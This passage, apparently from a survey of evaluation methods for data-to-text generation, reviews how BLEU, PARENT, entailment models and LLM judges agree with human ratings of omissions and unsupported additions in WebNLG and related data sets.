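For WebNLG 2020, Castro Ferreira and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the five human ratings, again over individual texts. BERTScore and BLEURT also use references, but they compare a language model's numerical representations of words, so they can match some paraphrases. TER's sign is reversed here so that higher always means closer agreement.

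| Score | Coverage | Relevance | Correctness | Text structure | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| chrF++ | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| TER | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| BLEURT | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Based on its squared correlations with the human ratings, BLEU explains 7% of the variation in coverage, 8% in relevance, 12% in correctness and 14% in fluency, so at this level it is a weak measure of all four. Relevance is the criterion closest to measuring unsupported additions. In Russian, BLEU's correlations with the same criteria, before squaring, were between 0.14 and 0.23.

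In GEM 2024, Sedoc and colleagues compared rankings of six systems over all the English data. BLEU's ranking matched people's rankings for grammaticality and fluency clearly better than those for omissions and additions. METEOR and chrF++ also correlated significantly with grammaticality and fluency. BERTScore ranked the six systems in the same order as BLEU, even though it is meant to capture meaning. Large language models matched people's rankings better than any of these scores did.

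With six systems, a single unusual one can greatly affect a correlation. RDFpyrealb, the rule-based system, ranked third for omissions and last for fluency, while the other five finished in the same order on both criteria. An automatic score that reproduced the fluency ranking exactly but contained no information about facts would still have a rank correlation of 0.66 with the omissions ranking. A fairly high correlation with accuracy is therefore not evidence that a score measures accuracy.

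### Two systems with similar BLEU scores

Two systems in WebNLG 2020 had similar BLEU scores but very different human ratings for coverage. FORGe 2020, the organisers' rule-based baseline, had a BLEU score of 0.406, and UPC-POE, a neural system, had 0.391. People rated FORGe at 92.9 for coverage and UPC-POE at 75.8, the lowest of all the systems.

The results for different kinds of input are more striking still:

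| Inputs | BLEU: FORGe | BLEU: UPC-POE | Coverage: FORGe | Coverage: UPC-POE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.406 | 0.391 | 92.9 | 75.8 |
| Familiar categories | 0.430 | 0.512 | 95.3 | 82.2 |
| New entities | 0.402 | 0.353 | 93.4 | 72.9 |
| New categories | 0.376 | 0.295 | 91.2 | 73.2 |

On familiar categories, UPC-POE scored much higher than FORGe on BLEU but 13 points lower on coverage. UPC-POE had trained on texts by the same kind of crowdworkers who wrote the references, so it had learned their usual phrases for each relation, while FORGe used its own fixed phrasing. On new categories UPC-POE lost this advantage, and the two systems' overall BLEU scores were nearly equal.

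The BLEU scores are based on the full test set of 1,779 inputs and the ratings on a sample of 178. This difference could shift the figures a little, but it is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap in coverage.

Other systems fit the same pattern. RALI and DANGNT-SGU, both rule-based, had BLEU scores of 0.403 and 0.407 and human coverage ratings of about 95. TGen, a neural system, had a higher BLEU score, 0.509, but a lower coverage rating, 88.2.

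### Paraphrases and one-word errors

Faithful texts can score badly because their wording differs from the references. In one example from Novikova and colleagues, the input described a hotel named the Donatello with internet access. A system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and the median human rating was 6 out of 6. The closest reference was "the donatello has internet", so the average overlap score, converted to the same scale, was only 1.4.

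Developers sometimes blame paraphrase for a low score when the output is poor. NILC had the lowest BLEU score in WebNLG 2020, at 0.320, and its developers suggested that it sometimes produced correct paraphrases of the references. That may be true, but people also rated its coverage at only 81.6. BLEU alone could not distinguish different wording from missing facts.

BLEU can give a high score to a false text that differs from its reference by only one word, and this problem gets worse as texts get longer. If a 40-word text matches its reference except for a wrong year in the middle, one word, two two-word sequences, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences fail to match, and BLEU is still 0.93. A harmless change in the same position, such as "but" for "and", would lower the score by the same amount.

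Word-overlap scores are worse at catching reversed relations. If the reference is "Hostilian is a child of Decius" and a system writes "Decius is a child of Hostilian", every word matches. BLEU falls to 0.56 only because some longer word sequences don't match, and an accurate rewording could easily score lower.

### References that disagree with the input

An overlap score can be no better than its references, and these often contain facts that the system never received. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of the references in the WikiBio data set contained information that was not in the infobox. WikiBio pairs Wikipedia infoboxes, which are small tables of facts much like a set of triples about one person, with sentences from the same articles.

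Their main example is the American drummer Michael Dahlquist. The infobox lists his dates of birth and death, his birthplace (Seattle) and his occupation, but no band. In the reference, he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The table compares three possible outputs, all of which begin with his name and correct dates.

| Output, after the name and dates | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
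| was a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The output with the invented band has the highest BLEU score because "in the" and "band" also occur in the reference. Correctly leaving the band out does not raise a system's score.

Mismatched pairs also cause problems in training, because they teach a model to add facts that aren't in the input, as the model that called Neff Maiava an Albanian actor did. If the test references have the same flaw, BLEU can rise as the model adds more of these facts, so developers who choose the version with the best score may be choosing a less accurate one.

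The harm done by automatically matched training data depends on a developer's other choices. In WebNLG 2020, UPC-POE, ORANGE-NLG and FBConvAI all used additional training material in which a program had matched text to data. UPC-POE and ORANGE-NLG had the two lowest coverage scores, but FBConvAI scored 93.2. The three systems differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

WebNLG's references are much cleaner, but some lacked a triple until Castro Ferreira and colleagues corrected them for the 2020 edition. When a reference is incomplete, an output loses points for every word it uses to express the missing fact. Several references for the same input reduce the problem if at least one is complete.

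Novikova and colleagues, however, found that overlap scores worked best on the data set with two references per input, and less well on those with more than five. They suggest that with many references, almost any output matches at least one of them. Some of the references also contained mistakes, such as "Fifth Floor does not allow childs", and a system that copied the mistake would score well.

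### How PARENT corrects for mismatched references

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT, the score in the last column of the Dahlquist table, to check a text against both the reference and the input. It first estimates w, how well the input supports a word sequence. In the simplest version, w is the share of the sequence's words that appear in the input table. For Dahlquist, "drummer" has a w of 1, "Silkworm" has 0, and "Seattle band" has 0.5.

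PARENT then calculates precision and recall:

- **Precision** is the average credit for the word sequences in the output. A sequence gets full credit if it occurs in the reference, and otherwise gets w. As in BLEU, the calculation covers sequences of one to four words. "Seattle, Washington" can therefore count as correct even though the reference doesn't mention Washington.
- **Recall against the reference** is the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains, with each sequence weighted by w. "Silkworm" has no weight, so a system loses nothing by leaving it out.
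- **Recall against the table** is the average share of each value's words that appear, in the right order, in the output.

The two kinds of recall combine as follows, where λ sets the importance of the table:

recall = (recall against reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against table)^λ

The final score for a text is the F-score of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. A system's score is the average over its texts.

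If the table for the Bean example contains his birthplace and birth year, the sentence with 1923 expresses only one of the two values, so its recall against the table is 0.5. The paraphrase about his birthplace expresses both and gets 1. PARENT gives each value equal weight here, however few words it has, so a wrong year lowers the score far more than it does under BLEU.

But single-word precision for the sentence with 1923 is still 8/9. The simple version of w also ignores relations. "Alan Bean died in Wheeler Texas in 1932" has full recall against the table because it contains both values. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of w also don't recognise paraphrases between table and text.

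PARENT also gives full credit to anything in the reference, even if the input doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" by itself. That assumption was reasonable for 2019 models, which learned mainly from the data set, but it is less safe for a large language model that was probably trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article and could add the band from there.

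Parikh and colleagues adapted PARENT for tables in which only some cells are highlighted. In the original, a text could gain recall by mentioning any cell. Their version gives this credit only for highlighted cells, but still uses the whole table for precision. Anyone applying PARENT to a knowledge graph must similarly choose between scoring against the input triples and scoring against the wider graph.

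### What the validation of PARENT found

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected human judgements of the output of 16 models on 1,100 WikiBio examples. Crowdworkers saw a table and two texts and chose the better summary, considering naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness. The instructions told them to penalise a text for including any information that was not in the table, even if it was true.

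Under this rule, the references scored only 0.20 on a scale calculated from the crowdworkers' choices, while the best type of model scored 0.40. A reference gets a perfect BLEU score by definition, so BLEU was measuring closeness to texts that people liked less than some of the outputs.

PARENT correlated better with the human scores than existing measures such as BLEU and ROUGE. This held for four different types of model and for 13 versions of the best one, whose outputs were equally fluent and differed mainly in how much information they included and how accurate it was. The correlation also stayed high as the researchers varied the share of mismatched references. They conclude that PARENT is also suitable for WebNLG, although that dataset's cleaner references leave less for PARENT to correct.

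PARENT did about as well as an approach that uses a second model to recover the table from the output, so its main advantage was that it was easier to use. The second model was inaccurate, with an F-score of only 35%.

The validation is limited as evidence about hallucination. Crowdworkers gave one overall preference, so PARENT's agreement with them may partly reflect informativeness or style. The correlation across four types of model also has only four data points. The 13 versions of one model are better evidence because fluency hardly varied among them.

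### Overlap scores as a rough guide to systems

Defenders of overlap scores usually argue that they were never meant for single sentences. Errors in scoring individual texts may average out over hundreds, leaving a fair ranking of systems. Novikova and colleagues found that the scores performed poorly on individual texts, but consider them reliable at system level and useful during development. Reiter and Belz are more cautious, accepting BLEU-like scores as a supplement to human ratings of language quality but advising against using them to evaluate content.

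There is little evidence that word-overlap scores reliably show which system is more accurate. Novikova and colleagues had only three comparisons, each between two systems on one data set. In all three, the system with more overlap also had the higher informativeness rating, but this would happen by chance one time in eight, and one of the differences in ratings wasn't significant.

The other studies also evaluated few systems. The table shows how large a correlation must be to reach significance at the usual 5% level. The figures are for Pearson correlations, and the thresholds for rank correlations are slightly higher.

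| Study | Number compared | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GEM 2024 | 6 systems | 0.81 |
| Reiter and Belz | 7 sources of text | 0.75 |
| Shimorina | 9 systems | 0.67 |
| WebNLG 2020 | 16 systems | 0.50 |
| WebNLG 2020 | About 2,850 texts | 0.04 |

Reiter and Belz used a less demanding test, and say that none of their correlations would be significant under a strict one.

WebNLG 2020 is the largest of these comparisons, and its published averages can be used to check the defence directly. The correlations below are between each system's BLEU score and its average human ratings. The "four weakest" are ORANGE-NLG, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, NILC and UPC-POE.

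| Systems included | Number | BLEU and coverage | BLEU and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Neural only | 12 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| All except the four weakest | 12 | −0.07 | 0.94 |
| Neural, except the four weakest | 8 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

At system level, BLEU scores track human fluency ratings very well whichever systems are included, but how well they track coverage ratings depends almost entirely on the selection. BLEU can separate very poor neural systems from good ones, which supports the modest claim that it helps developers notice when something has gone wrong. Among the 12 better systems, it doesn't show which ones leave facts out, mostly because the four rule-based systems produce texts that are complete but worded unlike the references.

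Even the 0.56 for all systems is very uncertain. With 16 systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.83.

METEOR does better, correlating with coverage at 0.85 over all 16 systems. This agrees with Shimorina's result for 2017, and may reflect the greater weight METEOR gives to covering the reference. Without the four weakest systems, the correlation falls to 0.40, which is not significant.

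An overlap score is therefore safest for comparing versions of the same system, whose wording is similar, and for catching large failures. It is least safe for comparing rule-based systems with neural models, or a model trained on WebNLG with a prompted language model that has its own style. Strong fluency results don't make up for this weakness. In an earlier evaluation that Reiter and Belz describe, when readers found one forecast easier to read and another more accurate, they judged the accurate one more appropriate overall in 55% of cases and the readable one in 18%.

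### How much of the gap comes from noisy ratings

A low correlation can also result from noise in the human ratings, since random disagreement between raters limits how closely any measure can match them. Novikova and colleagues report a reliability of 0.45 for their ratings. If this applies to the combined ratings of three people, the highest possible correlation is the square root of 0.45, about 0.67. If it applies to one rater, the limit for three raters combined is about 0.84. Noise therefore lowered their correlations somewhat, but the highest correlation for an overlap score, 0.30, was still well below either limit.

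In the WebNLG 2020 results, BLEURT had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings of coverage, compared with 0.27 for BLEU. Both metrics were tested on the same texts, references and ratings, so the difference must come from the metrics themselves. Random error in the ratings would lower both correlations, and may explain some of the gap between 0.49 and a perfect correlation of 1.

Random disagreement among raters also can't easily explain why BLEU correlates better with fluency ratings than with accuracy ratings. The raters in GEM 2024 agreed less about fluency and grammar than about omissions and additions, so random disagreement should have weakened the correlations with fluency more, but Sedoc and colleagues found weaker correlations with accuracy. A bias shared by the raters is harder to rule out. If raters give fluent texts higher marks for accuracy, BLEU will seem to measure accuracy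 better than it does, and the real gap between the two correlations is wider than the published one.

Cleaner ratings would raise the correlations but would not solve the main problem with using word-overlap scores to measure hallucination, which is that a score can change for several reasons. BLEU can fall because a model invents more facts, omits more facts or just uses different wording, and it can rise because the model has learned to add the kind of detail its references contain. Someone has to compare the text with the triples to find out which happened.

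## Automated judges checked against human labels

Reference-free measures compare a generated text directly with its triples, so nobody has to write references, and an accurate paraphrase shouldn't score lower because of its wording. Early measures checked for names or tested whether the text and the triples implied each other. Most recent work uses large language models as judges. Researchers test all of these measures against human labels, so a measure can score lower for being right when a label is wrong.

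### Matching names and testing entailment

*Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021) describes a program that searches a text for every subject and object in the source triples, allowing for pronouns, date formats and small differences in spelling. The score is the share of these entities that the program finds. Among WebNLG 2017 texts with at least one entity apparently missing, the score correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of semantic adequacy.

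But a text can name every entity and still be wrong. "Decius is a child of Hostilian" would get the maximum entity score, although Decius was the father. Faille and colleagues checked 41 texts that had the lowest possible human rating and an entity score above 0.9. Of these, 25 named every entity but still contained an error, usually in a relation. The program also wrongly reported missing entities in texts from good systems. Every entity it reported missing from RALI's texts was there.

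Models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, a task called natural language inference, can also check relations. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* explains how to apply one to triples. A program turns each triple into a plain sentence, such as "The birth year of Alan Bean is 1932." If any of these sentences doesn't follow from the generated text, the model reports an omission for that sentence. If the generated text doesn't follow from all the sentences together, it reports a hallucination.

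The model's verdicts matched the 2017 crowd ratings, sorted into correct and incorrect, more than 75% of the time. The researchers examined 100 disagreements and sided with the model in 42. Some of these were accurate texts that the crowd had apparently marked down for poor grammar. Because the second check covers the whole text at once, it can detect unsupported content but can't identify which parts are unsupported or how much there is.

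Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to estimate precision, the share of the text's facts that are in the graph, and recall, the share of the graph's facts that are in the text. In one of their examples, the graph gives Alan Bean's birth date, degree and birthplace. The text "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas and was in the Apollo 12 mission" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

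To make training data, they kept accurate WebNLG texts and changed the graphs. Removing a triple from the graph turns part of the text into an addition, and adding a triple creates an omission. Machine translation supplied the texts in other languages. For the test, people rated 50 texts in each of four languages on how much of the text was in the graph and how much of the graph was in the text:

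| Language | Precision: correlation with people | Precision: agreement between people | Recall: correlation with people | Recall: agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Russian | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Welsh | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Maltese | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The Maltese annotators' agreement on recall, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was as high as in any other language, so noisy labels don't explain the correlation of 0.30. Machine-translated training data may partly explain it. The researchers chose texts with a wide spread of scores, which makes high correlations easier to reach than on the output of one good system.

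### Judges that give a score

An LLM judge needs only instructions to produce a score, answers to yes-or-no questions, or a list of errors. Given "Alan Bean, a painter, was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1942" and the correct triples, it might return a score of 2 out of 5, answer "no" when asked whether the triples support every fact, or list "a painter" and "1942" with a label for each.

In *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) compared LLM scores with older measures, testing 29 measures on two sets of 100 texts. One set came from the 2017 WebNLG ratings. The other contained new texts about people and cities, generated by five systems, so no model could have seen it in training. Three people had rated each text from 1 to 3. The researchers ran every measure once on the raw triples and once after replacing underscores and other special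 characters with spaces. The table gives correlations with the average human rating for some of the measures.

| Measure | 2017 texts: raw triples | 2017 texts: cleaned | New texts: raw triples | New texts: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three LLMs, combined | **0.635** | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| Command R+ (one of the three) | 0.518 | 0.214 | 0.727 | 0.729 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | **0.733** |
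| SBERT (similarity of meaning) | 0.507 | 0.582 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| METEOR | 0.206 | 0.379 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |

Overlap measures did badly when they compared the generated text directly with the input triples. BLEU's correlation with human judgments on the 2017 data was only about 0.2, compared with 0.59 in Shimorina's study, which used reference texts. A lower correlation is expected because a list of triples shares few word sequences with a sentence.

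BLEURT and the LLMs are effectively tied on the new texts, although BLEURT ranked first. With 100 texts, its correlation of 0.733 with human ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.81. Even BLEURT accounts for only about half of the variation in those ratings.

The LLMs' results on the 2017 texts are more worrying, because replacing underscores with spaces in the triples, which changes no facts, cut the combined correlation from 0.635 to 0.367. Huidrom and colleagues think the models had almost certainly seen these data in training, and that cleaning the triples made it harder for them to recognise which text belonged with which input. If so, some of the original correlation came from memorisation. The new texts are the safer test, and cleaning their triples barely changed the combined correlation.

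### Good rankings, generous scores

For GEM 2024, Sedoc and colleagues used o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as judges. Together they produced over 184,000 ratings, and the three commercial models cost less than $60 in total. These are the average accuracy scores over all the English data, out of 7:

| System | No omissions: people | No omissions: LLMs | No additions: people | No additions: LLMs |
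|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 | 6.85 | 5.66 | 6.80 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.58 | 6.57 | 5.60 | 6.83 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 | 6.78 | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.43 | 6.56 | 5.31 | 6.74 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.73 | 6.19 | 4.56 | 6.60 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.47 | 5.46 | 4.31 | 5.92 |

The rank correlation between human and LLM scores was 0.94 for both criteria. With six systems, this means that for each criterion the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. For omissions, that pair was DipInfo-UniTo and RDFpyrealb, which people had scored almost equally, at 5.58 and 5.57.

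The scores themselves were much less alike. On average, LLMs scored the texts 1.1 points higher than people did for omissions and 1.5 points higher for additions. For additions, people put OSU CompLing 1.1 points behind the best system, while the LLMs put it only 0.2 behind. Someone reading only the LLM scores would conclude that OSU CompLing almost never adds anything.

Agreement was also weaker on individual texts, where most correlations between human and LLM ratings were 0.4 to 0.5 in English. Noise in the human ratings and the LLMs' frequent ratings of 7 probably both contribute, and averaging over 1,080 texts per system hides their effects.

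Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, conclude that the best LLMs predict overall human ratings better than individual human judges do. They gave three models the WebNLG 2020 instructions word for word. The models' combined scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for coverage, 0.94 for relevance and 0.97 for correctness, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 for individual human judges.

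This comparison is probably unfair to people. The published averages for the 17 sources of text reproduce the LLM's 0.93 for coverage, so that figure compares whole systems. The human figure appears to compare ratings of the same text, without the benefit of averaging over 178 texts. The 0.93 also depends heavily on the four weakest systems. Without them and the human references, it falls to 0.57, which is still far better than BLEU's correlation of −0.07 with coverage for the same 12 systems.

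### Judges that label individual errors

An LLM marks error spans by copying out the words at fault and labelling each span, as GPT-4 did when Kasner and Dušek used it as a second annotator. Like human annotators, it has nothing to mark when a fact is missing from the text. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues extended the comparison between human and LLM marks in 2025.

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, get round this by labelling facts instead of words. Their judge marks each input triple as correct, incorrect or omitted, then writes out any extra facts in the text as new triples. They fine-tuned small open models for the job and compared them with larger models that had only a prompt. On WebNLG texts with artificial errors, these were the F-scores:

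| Judge | Omitted | Incorrect | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 81.7% | 78.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.8% | 96.9% | 79.2% |

GPT-5.1 scored only 18% under a strict scoring rule. A judge can copy an omitted triple from the input, but for an extra fact it has to compose a triple that matches the expected answer exactly. If a text adds that NASA selected Bean in 1963, a judge that returns (Alan Bean, joinedNasa, 1963) instead of (Alan Bean, selectedByNasa, 1963) gets no credit. The fine-tuned models had learned the data set's relation names and trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test.

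The advantage of fine-tuning shrinks on human ratings. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues used the roughly 50 English texts that Soto Martinez and colleagues had collected and the much larger set from WebNLG 2020. The table gives correlations over individual texts.

| Measure | Small set: precision | Small set: recall | WebNLG 2020: precision | WebNLG 2020: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions (2020) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
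| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On the small set, the 8-billion-parameter model does very well, but the larger model from the same family does worse than the method from 2020. Such erratic results are a reason to distrust a ranking based on 50 texts. On WebNLG 2020, all four perform about equally. They may be equally good, or the crowd's ratings may be too noisy to show which is best.

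On restaurant descriptions with human error labels, every measure detected additions poorly. The best F-score was 78% for texts with something missing but only 32% for texts with something added. The annotators also barely agreed about additions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10. Some prompted models flagged far too many texts. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, found 93% of the texts labelled as having additions, but only 4% of its flags were correct.

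### The October 2026 study

Priyanka and colleagues tested judges on the output of much newer systems and sorted the human-labelled errors by type. They compared two fine-tuned models, T5-large and T5-Gemma2, with four recent LLMs that had only instructions and three examples. Two more LLMs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as judges. They answered three questions about the faithfulness of each text:

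- Does the graph support every fact in the text?
- Are all the names, values and numbers correct?
- Are all the relations correct, with none reversed or contradicted?

To measure coverage, the judges also marked whether the text described each triple. The table shows the results for the 2017 WebNLG test set, which has 1,862 graphs.

| System | BLEU | Failed a faithfulness question: DeepSeek | Failed a faithfulness question: GLM | Triples missing: DeepSeek | Triples missing: GLM |
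|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.586 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.555 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| T5-Gemma2 | 0.554 | 23.2% | 16.4% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.537 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.529 | 9.7% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 9.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

T5-large ranked first by BLEU but fifth of six by both judges' ratings. It also had the highest BLEU score on DART, a larger data set that includes WebNLG, though Gemma-4-31B scored slightly higher on the 2020 WebNLG test set. On all three data sets, both judges rated the two fine-tuned models less faithful than every prompted model.

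The fine-tuned models did worst on larger graphs. By DeepSeek's labels, 8% of T5-large's texts failed a faithfulness question when the graph had one or two triples, and 26% failed when it had four or more. The share of texts missing a triple rose from 3% to 27%.

The judges agreed fairly well about the fine-tuned models, with a kappa of 0.62 for T5-large and 0.68 for T5-Gemma2. For the prompted models, kappa was only 0.32 to 0.45. Kappa tends to fall when errors are rare, but Priyanka and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to each judge producing its own false alarms where there are few real errors.

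### What the human labels add

The human labels cover the texts that T5-large and Nemotron generated from 110 of the graphs. The annotator answered the same faithfulness questions as the judges. A second researcher made the final decision on every failure the annotator recorded and on everything the judges flagged but the annotator passed.

| Texts out of 110 | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
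| **Faithfulness failures, human labels** | 14 | 9 |
| Flagged by DeepSeek | 21 (11 correctly) | 6 (1 correctly) |
| Flagged by GLM | 14 (11 correctly) | 2 (0 correctly) |
| **Texts with an omission, human labels** | 11 | 1 |
| Flagged by DeepSeek | 16 (10 correctly) | 2 (1 correctly) |
| Flagged by GLM | 13 (9 correctly) | 1 (1 correctly) |

The judges were good at finding omissions and identified the same missing triples as the annotator. Most of their extra flags were not entirely wrong, because the text had expressed those triples incorrectly or without some qualifying detail.

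They also did well on T5-large's ten contradictions and corrupted names, of which DeepSeek caught all ten and GLM eight. But of the twelve unsupported additions, three by T5-large and nine by Nemotron, the judges flagged only one. (The counts by type cover 13 of T5-large's 14 failures, and the paper doesn't account for the other.)

The automated judges exaggerated Nemotron's lead over T5-large because they missed almost all errors of the only faithfulness type that Nemotron made. By the human labels, T5-large failed about 1.6 times as often as Nemotron, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). By DeepSeek's flags, T5-large failed 3.5 times as often, and by GLM's, seven times as often.

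The instructions don't fully explain why the judges missed unsupported additions. The first question included an example of one, in which a text says that a book was published in English although the graph gives only its country, the United States. On the full data set, the judges caught some additions of one kind, where the text gives a relation more meaning than the graph does, such as "plays for" in place of "club". The additions they missed were plausible, so perhaps the judges accepted them for the same reason as a human rater who happens to know that NASA selected Bean in 1963. The study tested neither this explanation nor whether the judges would have done better with their reasoning mode, which the researchers had switched off.

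The human labels have weaknesses too. They come from one annotator, and the second researcher could see the judges' explanations while deciding who was right. Priyanka and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the final labels towards the judges. They also note that errors missed by both the annotator and the judges are not counted, so the judges' true detection rates could be lower. Both problems would make the judges look better than they are, which makes their failure on additions more convincing. Still, twelve additions is a small sample, and detecting one of them is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 38%. A more lenient annotator might also have accepted some of the twelve as reasonable inferences.

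### Which human tasks a judge can take over

An LLM judge can replace people for ranking systems that clearly differ, at least in English. GEM's judges did this at very little cost and better than overlap scores. Relying on an LLM judge to choose between two close systems isn't safe, especially if one system is fine-tuned or rule-based and the other is a prompted LLM, because the two are likely to make different kinds of error.

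An automated judge can screen texts for omissions, contradictions and corrupted names before a person reads them. DeepSeek flagged 16 of T5-large's 110 texts for omissions, including 10 of the 11 that had them. A person who checked only those 16 would miss one real case. People still need to check the flags, particularly for a good system. Of the six Nemotron texts that DeepSeek flagged for faithfulness, five were false alarms.

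People still have to read every text for unsupported additions, because a judge's failure to flag any is only weak evidence that there are none. Having more than one person read each text would be sensible, given how poorly annotators agreed about additions in restaurant descriptions. The need for human reading limits how much work the judges save on text from recent LLMs, since additions may be most of the errors left to find.

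A judge's failure rate isn't a substitute for a human error count either. In principle, researchers can correct it with a small human-labelled sample:

estimated failures = texts flagged × precision ÷ recall

For T5-large, DeepSeek's precision was 11/21 and its recall 11/14. Multiplying its 21 flags by precision and dividing by recall gives 14 failures, which matches the human count by construction. The same correction turns its 6 flags for Nemotron into 4 failures, but people found 9. Each system therefore needs its own human sample, and probably a new one whenever a developer changes the model.

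LLM judges may also be useful for checking human evaluations. Huidrom and Belz looked at two attempts to repeat the same human evaluation of basketball reports that had produced contradictory results. For coherence, the combined LLM verdicts correlated at 0.99 with one attempt and −0.63 with the other. They take this as a sign that the attempt the LLMs agreed with was the better one. It is at least a good reason to re-examine the other. However, the criteria were coherence, grammar and repetition, and judges that are reliable on those could still miss an invented fact.
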